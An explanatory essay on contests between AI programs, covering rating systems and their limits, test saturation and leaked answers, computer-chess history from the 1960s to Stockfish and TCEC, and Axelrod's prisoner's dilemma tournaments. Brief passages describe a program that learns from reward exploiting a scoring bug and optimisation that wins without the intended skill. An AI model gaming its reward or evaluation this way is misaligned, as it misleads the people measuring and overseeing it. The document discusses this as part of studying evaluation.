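# Contests between AI systems: what they measure, what they speed up and what they teach the contestants

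## How a contest between programs works and how its result becomes a score

In a contest between AI systems, computer programs play a game or carry out some other task against one another, under rules that determine the result. Programmers have held such contests since the 1960s, when they began to match chess programs against each other. The Computer Olympiad, which started in London in 1989, has awarded titles in Go, bridge, Scrabble and dominoes, and robots have played football at other events. The newest entrants are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including moves, plans and program code. They now play chess, poker and a party game about lying on public sites such as Kaggle Game Arena.

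### The entrants and the rules

Each entrant is an agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. A chess program, for example, takes in a position and picks a move. A language model needs help to do this because it only takes in and produces text, so the organisers wrap it in a harness. The harness consists of software and written instructions. It describes the position to the model in words, reads a move from the model's answer and determines what happens if the answer makes no sense. The harness can determine the result of a game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess contest in which a model gets no list of legal moves and loses the game after four illegal answers in the same position. A model may therefore lose because it plays chess badly or because it loses track of the pieces.

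In a head-to-head contest, an agent's result depends on which other agents it meets. In a fixed test, every system gets the same questions and is marked against the same answers, so a score of 80% doesn't depend on who else took the test. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, people understood the results at once because they already had a rough idea of how strong a human champion is. A match between two programs lacks that reference point, but it is sometimes the only useful match left. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that once programs have trained far beyond human level, researchers can only really evaluate them against each other.

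The set of entrants is called the field, and the organisers have to decide who in it plays whom. In a knockout bracket, the loser of each match is eliminated. This is quick and exciting, but the second-best entrant can go out in the first round if it meets the best. In a round robin, every entrant plays every other. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use brackets for the public and a full round robin for their analysis. A round robin with n entrants has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs many games. One chess tournament for 18 language models, at 40 games a pair, took 6,120 games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) replayed its records under a rule that schedules fewer games for a pair once it is fairly clear who is stronger, and got almost the same ranking from 1,462 games.

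Each program in a pair also has to play some games as the first player, because the first player in Four in a Row can force a win. A single game between two very good players therefore only shows which one went first.

Most of the games in these contests are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In two-player poker, for example, one player wins the chips that the other loses. But in the bargaining game that Plomecka and colleagues use, both sides can gain something if they reach a deal, and both get nothing if they don't. An agent can do well there without the other side doing badly, so the two kinds of game probably reward different behaviour.

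### What people use contests for

People hold these contests for spectacle, measurement and training, and a single event often serves more than one purpose. People like to watch a match and see who wins. Researchers usually say they want to measure which program is better, by how much, and whether this year's programs are better than last year's.

Training is the use of contests that outsiders see least. A program plays a very large number of games and adjusts itself to increase its reward, a number such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its opponent is often a copy or an older version of itself, which is called self-play.

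In contests of this last sort, the programs learn from winning and losing. In most public tournaments, a program stays the same after a loss until its programmers go through the game records, find the fault and write a new version for the next year. The two arrangements can look identical to a spectator, but programs that learn from their own games can improve faster because they don't have to wait for a programmer to revise them. The arrangements also differ in who decides what counts as an improvement. A programmer who notices that her entry wins through a bug in the scoring can decide not to use the trick, while a program that learns from reward alone will use it more often because it wins.

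### From wins and losses to a rating

A table of raw results gets hard to read once there are dozens of entrants, and a simple count of wins treats a victory over the champion the same as a victory over the weakest player in the hall. Ratings are an attempt to fix both problems. The best-known system comes from Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised it for human chess players around 1960. Every player gets a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how the two players will share the points when they meet. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

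E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

With equal ratings, the exponent is 0, ten to the power 0 is 1, and E is 1/2. If A leads by 200 rating points, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or about 76%. A lead of 400 rating points gives about 91%. These percentages are shares of the points scored, not of the games won, so a player who wins 60 games out of 100, draws 32 and loses 8 also scores 76%.

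Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Their version gives each player a positive strength and says that A beats B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

so a player three times as strong as another wins three games in four. To get from this to Elo's version, take the logarithm (base 10) of each strength and multiply by 400. A lead of 200 points then means that one player is about 3.16 times as strong as the other. The model is the same, and only the units differ.

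The formula predicts results from ratings, but organisers need to work out ratings from results. Elo's own method updates ratings after each game. A player's rating moves by a constant, usually 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual score and the expected one. With a constant of 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. This method suits human players, whose strength changes over the years. A finished program doesn't change between games, so the order of its games doesn't matter, and organisers can instead take all the results together and find the set of ratings that makes them most likely. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, if every pair has played, the ratings fit best exactly when each player's total expected score against all opponents equals its actual total.

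A rating is an estimate, and it takes many games to make it precise. If two programs play 40 games and each win 20, a true gap of about 100 points in either direction is still quite possible by the usual statistical standard. Good leaderboards therefore show a range next to each rating, and a 15-point lead after a weekend of games is very weak evidence that one program is stronger.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so somebody has to choose where to put zero. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls its scale "an arbitrary one" in its rating regulations. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model in their chess contest at 0, and Balduzzi and colleagues make all the ratings add up to 0. A rating of 1300 on a leaderboard for language models therefore can't be compared with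 a human club player's 1300 unless the models have played opponents rated on the human scale.

Ratings can also hide progress over time. If every program in a field improves by the same amount from one year to the next, the ratings stay the same. The remedy is to keep some old entrants in the field. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of a group of unchanged models fixed as new ones join, so that each newcomer is measured against a fixed reference. Even then, they warn, the ratings depend on which models and games are in the pool.

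### Where a single number fails

Elo's formula assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must have an even larger advantage over C. This assumption fails completely in rock, paper, scissors, and to a lesser degree in some serious games.

Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A 70% score corresponds to a lead of about 147 points, so A should be 147 points above B and B 147 above C, which puts A 294 points above C. But C beats A, so C should be 147 points above A. The fitting method gives all three players the same rating. Each player scores 0.7 against one opponent and 0.3 against the other, and equal ratings predict 0.5 against each, so the actual and predicted totals are both 1.0. This is the best possible fit, but it predicts 50% for every match and is wrong by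 20 percentage points each time.

The problem gets worse if the field changes. If a second copy of B enters and the two copies draw level with each other, A has two opponents it usually beats and C has two that usually beat it. A's total rises to 1.7 points out of 3, while C's is only 1.3, and the fitted ratings put A about 70 points above C. A's predicted chance of beating C is now 60%, although C still wins 70% of their matches and no program plays any differently. Balduzzi and colleagues show more generally that adding copies of an agent inflates the ratings of the agents that beat it. Real fields contain many near-copies because one company will often enter several versions of the same model.

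Their paper also has a real cycle, among two partial versions of AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. One version relied on a network that estimates who is winning (the "value" network) and the other on a network that suggests moves (the "policy" network). The researchers fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight Go programs, these three among them, and compared the predictions with what had happened:

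| Match | Actual score of the first-named | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version v policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version v Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen v value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The researchers' extension of Elo gives each player two extra numbers that describe which opponents it does well or badly against, and with these numbers it picks the winner in all three.

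How much this matters depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as video games where people have seen cycles, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points to evidence of them in human chess, the game Elo designed his ratings for. Most fields of players can be ranked from weak to strong despite some cycles, and a single rating describes that ranking well enough. But it is a poor guide to a particular match between players with similar ratings. Signs of a problem show up in the full table of who beat whom, but not in a leaderboard that lists only ratings.

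### Saturation and memorised answers

Fixed tests have no cycles and no arbitrary zero, and they are much cheaper to run. But they saturate over time, meaning that the best systems all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and compared the spread among the top five scores on each with the error expected from a test of that size. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests did so, which makes this result weak evidence.

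The answers can also leak, because language models learn from text on the internet, which includes popular tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 had to guess a missing answer option in questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam. It produced the exact wording 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless many of the questions were in its training data.

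A head-to-head contest has no maximum score, because a new entrant can always beat the current leader. Murphy (2026) makes this argument in *Agent Island* for a contest in which seven language models try to eliminate each other through persuasion. There is also no answer key to memorise, since the opponent's choices keep producing new situations. Memorisation still helps a little. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that their models all favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence, and they added a second version of the contest that starts from 20 different openings.

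Contests can also saturate, though later. Murphy concedes that his would if models stopped getting better at it. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes how this would happen in a two-player zero-sum game. As the players approach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, none of them can outscore the others any more. Checkers is the clearest case, because mathematicians and programmers have shown that perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Perfect checkers programs would draw every game, and their ratings would stay equal. Games that are not zero-sum may remain useful as tests for longer, since they can have many equilibria with very different payoffs.

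A win rate is a proxy for something that people care about but can't measure directly, such as the ability to plan or negotiate. It is a good proxy as long as the agents that win are the ones that plan or negotiate well. But once programmers, or the programs themselves, optimize hard enough for winning itself, they may find ways to win that require neither skill.

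## Chess programs against chess programs, from the 1960s to today

Between 1959 and 1962, Alan Kotok and four other students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a chess program with advice from their teacher John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. It took five to twenty minutes per move and played about as well as an amateur with 100 games of experience. When McCarthy visited the Soviet Union in 1965, a group at the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow challenged him to a match against their own program, which became the first match between two chess programs. The operators sent the moves by telegraph, the four games took nine months, and the Moscow program won 3–1.

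The Kotok-McCarthy program picked out a few promising moves in each position and ignored the others, much as a person does. The Moscow program examined every legal move to a fixed depth. It drew the first two games, searching three single moves ahead, and won the last two, searching five ahead. Four games are very little evidence, and the Kotok-McCarthy program was three years out of date. Chess programmers argued for the next fifteen years about whether to examine a few moves or all of them, and settled the argument mostly by holding tournaments.

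### How a program chooses a move

A ply is a single move by one side. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, puts the average game at 84 plies, with about 38 legal moves at each. That makes more than 10^130 possible games, so no program can follow every line to checkmate. It has to stop after a few plies and estimate who is winning.

The guess comes from an evaluation function, which turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, counting White's pieces as plus and Black's as minus. Better ones also give points for things like control of important squares.

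The program then works backwards from these numbers with a method called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program stops there:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1, 7, 2 | 1 |
| C | 6, 2, 8 | 2 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the minimum of its row. White picks the maximum of these minimums, which is move A. In a deeper tree, the program takes the minimum at every level where Black moves and the maximum at every level where White moves.

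A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The program looks at all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 1. Black can therefore limit White to 1 or less, so B can't be better than A and the program skips the other two replies. At C it has to look at the 6 and the 2 before it can stop. It chooses A after evaluating six positions instead of nine.

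The saving is much larger in a real game. With 38 moves at every ply, a search four plies deep has about 2.1 million end positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs to examine only 2,887 of them. Perfect ordering lets a program search about twice as deep for the same effort, which is why programmers spend so much time on ways to guess which move to try first.

This pruning is safe because it only skips moves that can't change the result. But the evaluation can still be wrong. If the search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, the count shows White a pawn ahead, even if Black can take the queen on the next move. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they reduce it by searching further in positions where captures are still going on.

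### Searching every move or only the good ones

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, had described both kinds of search in 1950, calling the search of every move Type A and the search of selected moves Type B. The program he described in detail was Type A, but Ensmenger recounts that he preferred Type B because it was closer to how people play, and that he expected Type A programs to be slow and weak.

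Tournaments began to compare the two in 1970. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists, was planning a public demonstration of chess programs, and Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist, turned it into a competition with eight entrants. The competition ran almost every year until 1994. A world championship followed in Stockholm in 1974, with 13 entrants. Kaissa, which was developed from the Moscow program, won all its games there.

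The strongest program of the 1970s was Chess, written by Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen at Northwestern University. It won eight of the ten ACM tournaments from 1970 to 1979, the first three with selective search. The programmers then rewrote it to examine every move to a fixed depth, and it kept winning. Because the same team won with both methods, the titles alone can't show which was better.

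Its results against people are better evidence. Earlier programs had played at the level of weak club players. In February 1977 the rewritten program won the Minnesota Open, a human tournament, with five wins and no losses, and it reached a rating of about 2000, which the US federation calls "expert". Part of the improvement came from running on some of the fastest computers available. But searching every move also removed a weakness of selective programs, which sometimes discarded the best move without examining it.

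Belle and Chaos tied for first place at the third world championship, in Linz in 1980. Belle, which ran on special-purpose hardware and searched deeply with little knowledge of chess, won the playoff convincingly. *A Short History of Computer Chess* (Marsland, 1990) calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, an idea many researchers had found hard to accept. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's two builders, had also run a more controlled experiment, in which versions of Belle that differed only in search depth played each other. Each extra ply added about 200 rating points over most of the range he tried.

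Programmers moved away from selective search. Cray Blitz, which won the world championship in 1983, had started as a selective program and switched to searching every move once its programmers had a fast enough supercomputer. Marsland's own program, Awit, stayed selective and never did better than a tie for second place. By 1989 the hardware was good enough for Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University, to win the world title convincingly despite several programming errors.

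These events ranked individual programs poorly because each entrant played only four or five games. Kaissa and Chess never met in the 1974 championship, and the exhibition game that the organisers added afterwards ended in a draw. In 1986 four programs tied for first place. The combined results of many entrants over many years were fairly good evidence of a trend in favour of deep search on fast computers.

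### What the tournaments did to research

In 1965 Alexander Kronrod, who led the Moscow laboratory, had to justify using expensive computer time for chess, and he called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed this fruit fly because it is cheap, simple and quick to reproduce. Researchers took him to mean that chess was a small, convenient problem for studying thinking in general.

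Ensmenger, a historian of computing, takes the comparison between chess and the fruit fly more seriously than most people who used it. The fruit fly made it easy for geneticists to study how traits pass from parents to offspring, so they neglected other questions, such as how embryos develop. He argues that chess had a similar effect on artificial intelligence. Researchers said they had chosen chess for its clear rules, which checkers and Go also have. Besides clear rules, chess had prestige, a written notation, a large literature, a rating system and a calendar of tournaments.

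These advantages made progress easy to show. A program built on minimax got stronger on a faster computer, and the rating list showed the gain as a number. Researchers working on language or deduction had no comparable way to show progress, and in the 1970s their funding was shrinking. So chess researchers put their effort into fast search, which won tournaments. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of the field, had insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, but researchers who wanted to win stopped asking about the reasons. In Ensmenger's account, computers became very good at chess, but researchers learned little about intelligence, and people gradually stopped caring.

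McCarthy, whose own program was the selective one that lost to Moscow, had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. In *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a few weeks after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time "breeding racing Drosophila", which would have produced some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

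McCarthy named three things people do when they play chess that programs would need to do to solve harder problems. People ignore most moves. They also notice when a move resembles one that has already failed, and reject it unless something has changed. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs rejected the same bad move millions of times. Finally, people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, study each and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked his readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares high and 32 wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as normal chess, while programs would have too many moves to examine to search deeply.

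McCarthy proposed that tournaments should admit only programs with severe limits on computation, for example one second per move on a single model of personal computer. Programmers could then win only by making better use of each position their programs examined. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which ran the world championship, later took a small step in this direction. It limited the 2009 championship to ordinary machines with at most eight processor cores, dropped the limit a year later, and added a separate championship on identical computers. In 2022 the entrants in that event played on a small laptop. But identical computers can still be powerful, and nobody ran a major championship under limits as tight as McCarthy wanted.

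Despite both critics' objections, the tournaments produced progress that anyone could check, from weak club level in the 1960s to victories over grandmasters by the end of the 1980s, in a field with a long record of broken promises. Ensmenger grants this but doubts that it was the right kind of progress. The contests also spread methods that people still use. One is the transposition table, which stores positions the program has already evaluated so that it doesn't analyse them again when it reaches them by a different order of moves. Another is iterative deepening, in which the program searches one ply deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to decide which moves to try first in the next. In 1985 the computer scientist Richard Korf turned iterative deepening into a general method for solving puzzles and planning problems.

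Selective search also came back, in a form that programmers could test. A program using the "null move" method lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the program's position is still very good, it can probably cut the line short safely. Today's best programs cut away most of the tree with methods like this one because the pruned versions win more games. McCarthy was therefore too pessimistic about whether competition could reward efficiency.

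McCarthy's other complaint has held up better. Programs still don't divide a position into parts and reason about each, and null moves reveal almost nothing about how people think. Thompson, who had every reason to defend computer chess, came close to agreeing when he wrote in the preface to the 1990 book that contains Marsland's history that he hoped Go would become the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence "where chess has failed". Still, it isn't clear that the field would have learned much more without the tournaments. McCarthy mentions several researchers who used chess to study intelligence outside the tournaments, and his argument depends on what other people would have discovered with the same time and money, which nobody can measure.

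### Rybka and the value of a title

A championship title was also worth money. When the programmers who wrote Chess began to sell games for home computers, the games were advertised as the work of the world champion's creators. By the 2000s many leading programs were commercial products, and the world championship required every entry to be the original work of its named authors.

In June 2005 the French programmer Fabien Letouzey published the full source code of his program Fruit, which finished second in the world championship two months later. At the end of the year Vasik Rajlich released Rybka, which was clearly stronger than any other program on the market. Rybka won the world championship four times in a row, from 2007 to 2010.

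Other programmers suspected that Rajlich had copied parts of Fruit. Rybka's source code was secret, so they reverse-engineered the program he sold and compared its evaluation function with Fruit's. They found many of the same features, calculated in similar ways, and found that Fruit's formulas, with different numbers, would produce Rybka's tables of bonuses for placing each piece on each square. In 2011 the ICGA concluded that Rajlich had copied from Fruit and, in early versions, from another program, Crafty. It took away Rybka's titles, asked for the trophies and prize money back and banned Rajlich for life. Zappa now officially holds the 2007 title and HIARCS the 2008 title.

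Rajlich denied that Rybka contained game-playing code by other people, apart from standard exceptions. Some programmers defended him, arguing that everyone in computer chess learns from published programs and that using similar ideas in an evaluation function isn't the same as copying code. They also objected that Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, had helped run the investigation. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the chess federation, found that the ICGA had no proper basis in its own rules for a lifetime ban, but Rybka did not get its titles back.

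The games couldn't settle the dispute, because a copied evaluation function wins as many games as an original one. The tournament measured how well Rybka played, and nobody doubts that it played very well. The title was also supposed to reward the programmer's own work, but the organisers had to rely on a declaration that the work was original from someone who stood to gain from winning.

The championship had begun to shrink by then. It had 30 entrants in 1999 but only four in 2017 and in 2023. Teams had to travel to the event and move the pieces on a real board, and the strict originality rules also kept strong programs away. Three programs shared the title at the last championship, in 2024.

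### Stockfish and the two-point patch

Stockfish has been the strongest chess program for most of the past decade, and its source code is open. Anyone can propose a change, and whether it goes in depends on a match between the patched version and the old one, usually of tens of thousands of games. Since 2013, these matches have run on volunteers' computers through a testing system called Fishtest.

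The matches have to be this long because most useful patches add only one or two Elo points, and chance alone can easily shift the result of a 100-game match by 40 Elo points or more. A fixed match of 100,000 games would be precise enough, but it would waste a lot of computing on patches that are obviously bad after 5,000. Fishtest instead uses a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War to test military supplies with fewer samples.

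The developers set up two hypotheses, for example that the patch is worth 0 points and that it is worth 2. As the results come in, the system divides their probability if the patch were worth 2 points by their probability if it were worth nothing. The patch passes if this ratio reaches 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19, and the match continues until one of these happens. The number 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05, and it limits the chance of passing a patch that is worth nothing to about 5%, and likewise the chance of rejecting one that is worth 2 points.

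Suppose a patched version has won 12,700 games, lost 12,300 and drawn 25,000. It has scored 50.4%, and a true gain of 2 points predicts about 50.288%. For small differences like these, the natural logarithm of the ratio is close to

N × d × (m − 0.5 − d/2) / v

where N is the number of games, d is the extra score that 2 points should bring (0.00288), m is the average score (0.504) and v is the variance of a single result (0.125 if half the games are drawn). This gives 50,000 × 0.00288 × 0.00256 / 0.125, or about 2.95. The ratio is therefore about 19.1, and the patch has just passed. If the versions had won 12,500 games each, the ratio would be about 0.19 and the match would continue. They would have to stay level for almost 89,000 games before the patch failed. Fishtest counts games in pairs and scales the points a little differently, but the principle is the same.

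A patch that passes with about ten seconds of thinking time per side must then pass again with six times as much. Developers can also propose deleting code, and those patches pass as long as they don't make the program weaker. If developers added code for every small gain and never removed any, the program would soon become very hard to understand.

Fishtest accepts a patch because it wins, which is what McCarthy's critics of "sport" might have feared. But it is closer to a controlled experiment than any championship was. Both versions run under the same conditions, differ in one change, and play enough games to detect a very small effect. The main weakness is that the two versions are almost identical. A patch that works well in this test can be less useful against a different program, so the measured gains tend to shrink in matches against other programs.

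Programmers wrote Stockfish's evaluation function by hand, one chess idea at a time, until 2020, when they replaced most of it with a small neural network. The network is of a type called NNUE, which the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a relative of chess. Large networks such as the one in DeepMind's AlphaZero judge positions very well but are slow and need specialised chips, whereas NNUE is designed to run fast on an ordinary processor. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program adjusts the sums from the previous position instead of recalculating them. This lets Stockfish still examine millions of positions a second.

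*The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19* describes Stockfish's adoption of a neural network as a radical change to the architecture of the contest's most successful program. The developers reported that the first official version with a network won ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. They deleted the remaining handwritten evaluation in 2023. Stockfish is now partly a learning program, because training sets the numbers inside the network. But it doesn't learn from its tournament games, and a newly trained network has to win its match on Fishtest like any other patch.

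### Faster computers or better programs

Chess is one of the few areas where researchers can separate progress in hardware from progress in software, because old programs still run. They can run an old program on a new computer, or limit a new program to the computing power of an old machine, and have the old and new programs play each other.

Katja Grace found in a 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, that in many of the areas she studied, which included chess, better algorithms had brought between 50% and 100% as much improvement as better hardware. Hardware therefore accounted for between half and two-thirds of the combined improvement in those areas. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso estimated in 2022 that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in five areas, including chess and Go.

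More recently, Stockfish has improved without any help from faster machines. In early 2020 its developers rated Stockfish 11 as 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8, the late-2016 version that had lost to AlphaZero, which is a gain of about 50 points a year. The figures are the developers' own, but the program clearly improved. In 2020 a LessWrong writer, Hippke, tested Stockfish with less and less computing power and estimated that it would have matched the Deep Blue of 1997 on a home computer from 1994. McCarthy seems to have been right when he said in 1997 that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used.

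These percentages are approximate because the effects of hardware and software depend on each other. A better program gains more from a faster computer, so the two gains measured separately don't have to add up to the total. Improving a program also takes a lot of hardware for testing. Fishtest can find a two-point improvement only because volunteers' computers can play 50,000 games for it, which no chess programmer could have arranged in 1980. Some of the gain credited to software therefore comes from the better hardware used in testing.

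### The Top Chess Engine Championship

The strongest programs now meet online. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) began in 2010 and broadcasts its games around the clock. It runs in leagues, with promotion and relegation. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* lists 39 programs in six tiers for the season that began in November 2020. The two best programs in the top league play a 100-game final.

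Season 29 ran from January to April 2026. Stockfish won the final against Reckless, a relatively new program by Arseniy Surkov, by 59 points to 41. It was Stockfish's 19th title and its 12th in a row, according to *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, published by Chessdom, the site that organises the contest. For several years before that, Stockfish's opponent in the final had usually been Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

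A score of 59% corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. If the 100 games are treated as independent, the true lead could be anywhere from about 10 to 120 points. Shorter matches are much less reliable. Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the top league that season, but in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum discussion of the match, Blass (2026) dismissed the league result because it came from so few games. Even 70 games can mislead. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Sadler recounts that Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games of the Season 20 final. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three.

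Draws are a growing problem in computer chess. The best programs make so few serious mistakes that they would draw almost every game from the normal starting position. The organisers therefore choose openings that put one side at a disadvantage, and the programs play each opening twice, once with each colour. A program gains on its opponent only if it wins one of the two games and at least draws the other. These openings have greatly reduced the number of draws. According to Chessdom's records, the final in early 2018 had 78 draws in 100 games, while the final in 2026 had only 36.

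## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments and their successors

A chess program can only do well if its opponent does badly. In 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, published the results of two tournaments in a game without that restriction, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine the points:

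| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | 0 for the player, 5 for the opponent |
| Player defects | 5 for the player, 0 for the opponent | 1 point each |

Whatever the opponent does, a player gets more by defecting. If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, and if the opponent defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

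Axelrod's programs played the repeated version, in which the same two players meet for many rounds and remember the earlier ones. Defecting can then lose a player more points than it gains, because the opponent can retaliate. In theory, this deters defection only if the players don't know which round is the last. As Axelrod (1984) argues in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, players who know will both defect in the last round, because no retaliation can follow. Since they both expect this, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

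### Two victories for Tit for Tat

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the first tournament, which he described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 14, added one that chose at random, and ran a round robin in which each program also played a copy of itself. Every game lasted exactly 200 rounds.

Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with Tit for Tat, the simplest entry. The strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game. Each player would score 600 if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected.

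Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. The top eight entries were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well mostly because, when two of them met, they cooperated almost throughout and got about 600 points each.

Joss, another entry, played like Tit for Tat but defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. When the two met, Joss's defection in round 6 set off a series of alternating retaliations. Its defection in round 25 started a second series, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but each program scored less than half of what it would have if both had always cooperated.

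Axelrod concluded that the entrants had been too competitive. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the tournament. Axelrod had sent it out as an example of how to write an entry, but nobody submitted it.

He sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter the next tournament, the subject of *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, one of them ten years old. Each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so that nobody could plan for the end. Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again, and it won again.

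Tit for Two Tats, now entered by the biologist John Maynard Smith, came only 24th. Some entrants had read the advice to be forgiving and written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One called Tester defected in the first round to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, Tester cooperated to make up for the defection and then played Tit for Tat. If not, Tester soon began to defect every other round, which Tit for Two Tats never punished. But Tester came 46th, because its attempts at exploitation lost it more points against other opponents than they gained.

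Axelrod then simulated a long series of further tournaments, in which the number of copies of each program grew or shrank with its score. By the fiftieth generation the bottom third of the field had almost vanished. A program called Harrington, the only one in the top 15 that wasn't nice, multiplied for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs, but then it ran out of them and was extinct by generation 1,000. By then Tit for Tat was the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. The programs' behaviour was fixed in this simulation, but Axelrod let strategies evolve in later work, as *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) recounts.

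### How the field decides the winner

Tit for Tat won both tournaments without ever outscoring an opponent in a game. It defects only after its opponent has defected, so it can't earn the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator more often than its opponent does. It therefore either draws or loses by 5 points, as it did against Joss.

A small example shows how such a program can come first. Over 200 rounds, two Tit for Tats get 600 points each. If Tit for Tat meets a program that always defects, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, so it loses by 199 to 204. Two programs that always defect get 200 each. In a round robin of four programs, the totals are:

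| Field | Each Tit for Tat | Each Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Three Tit for Tats, one Always Defect | 600 + 600 + 199 = 1,399 | 3 × 204 = 612 |
| Two of each | 600 + 199 + 199 = 998 | 204 + 204 + 200 = 608 |
| One Tit for Tat, three Always Defects | 3 × 199 = 597 | 204 + 200 + 200 = 604 |

Tit for Tat plays the same way in all three fields but comes last in one. It needs only one partner to win. Two Tit for Tats would stay ahead of up to 391 defectors, because the 600 points from their game together outweigh their narrow losses to the defectors.

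The organiser's rules also affect the scores. Axelrod had every program play a copy of itself. With that extra game, the lone Tit for Tat in the bottom row would finish on 1,197 points and each defector on 804.

The result of the actual second tournament didn't depend on this rule. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the best average with or without the games against copies. But many of the programs make random choices, and Tit for Tat won only about 63% of the repetitions, so its original win involved some luck. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31%. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can also break out of a series of retaliations.

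The programs also cooperated often, in 75% of their moves. Knight and colleagues suggest that many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with Tit for Tat because they knew it had won before.

### Sixty entries from Southampton

If the winner depends on which strategies enter, a team can try to win by submitting many of them itself. In 2004 Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and his colleagues held a new tournament to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. It had 223 entries, 60 of them from a team at the University of Southampton led by Nick Jennings.

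The Southampton programs began each game with a set sequence of five to ten moves, which let them recognise each other. The helper programs then cooperated every round while the chosen winner defected, which gave the winner 5 points a round. If an opponent didn't produce the sequence, the helpers defected to keep its score down. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

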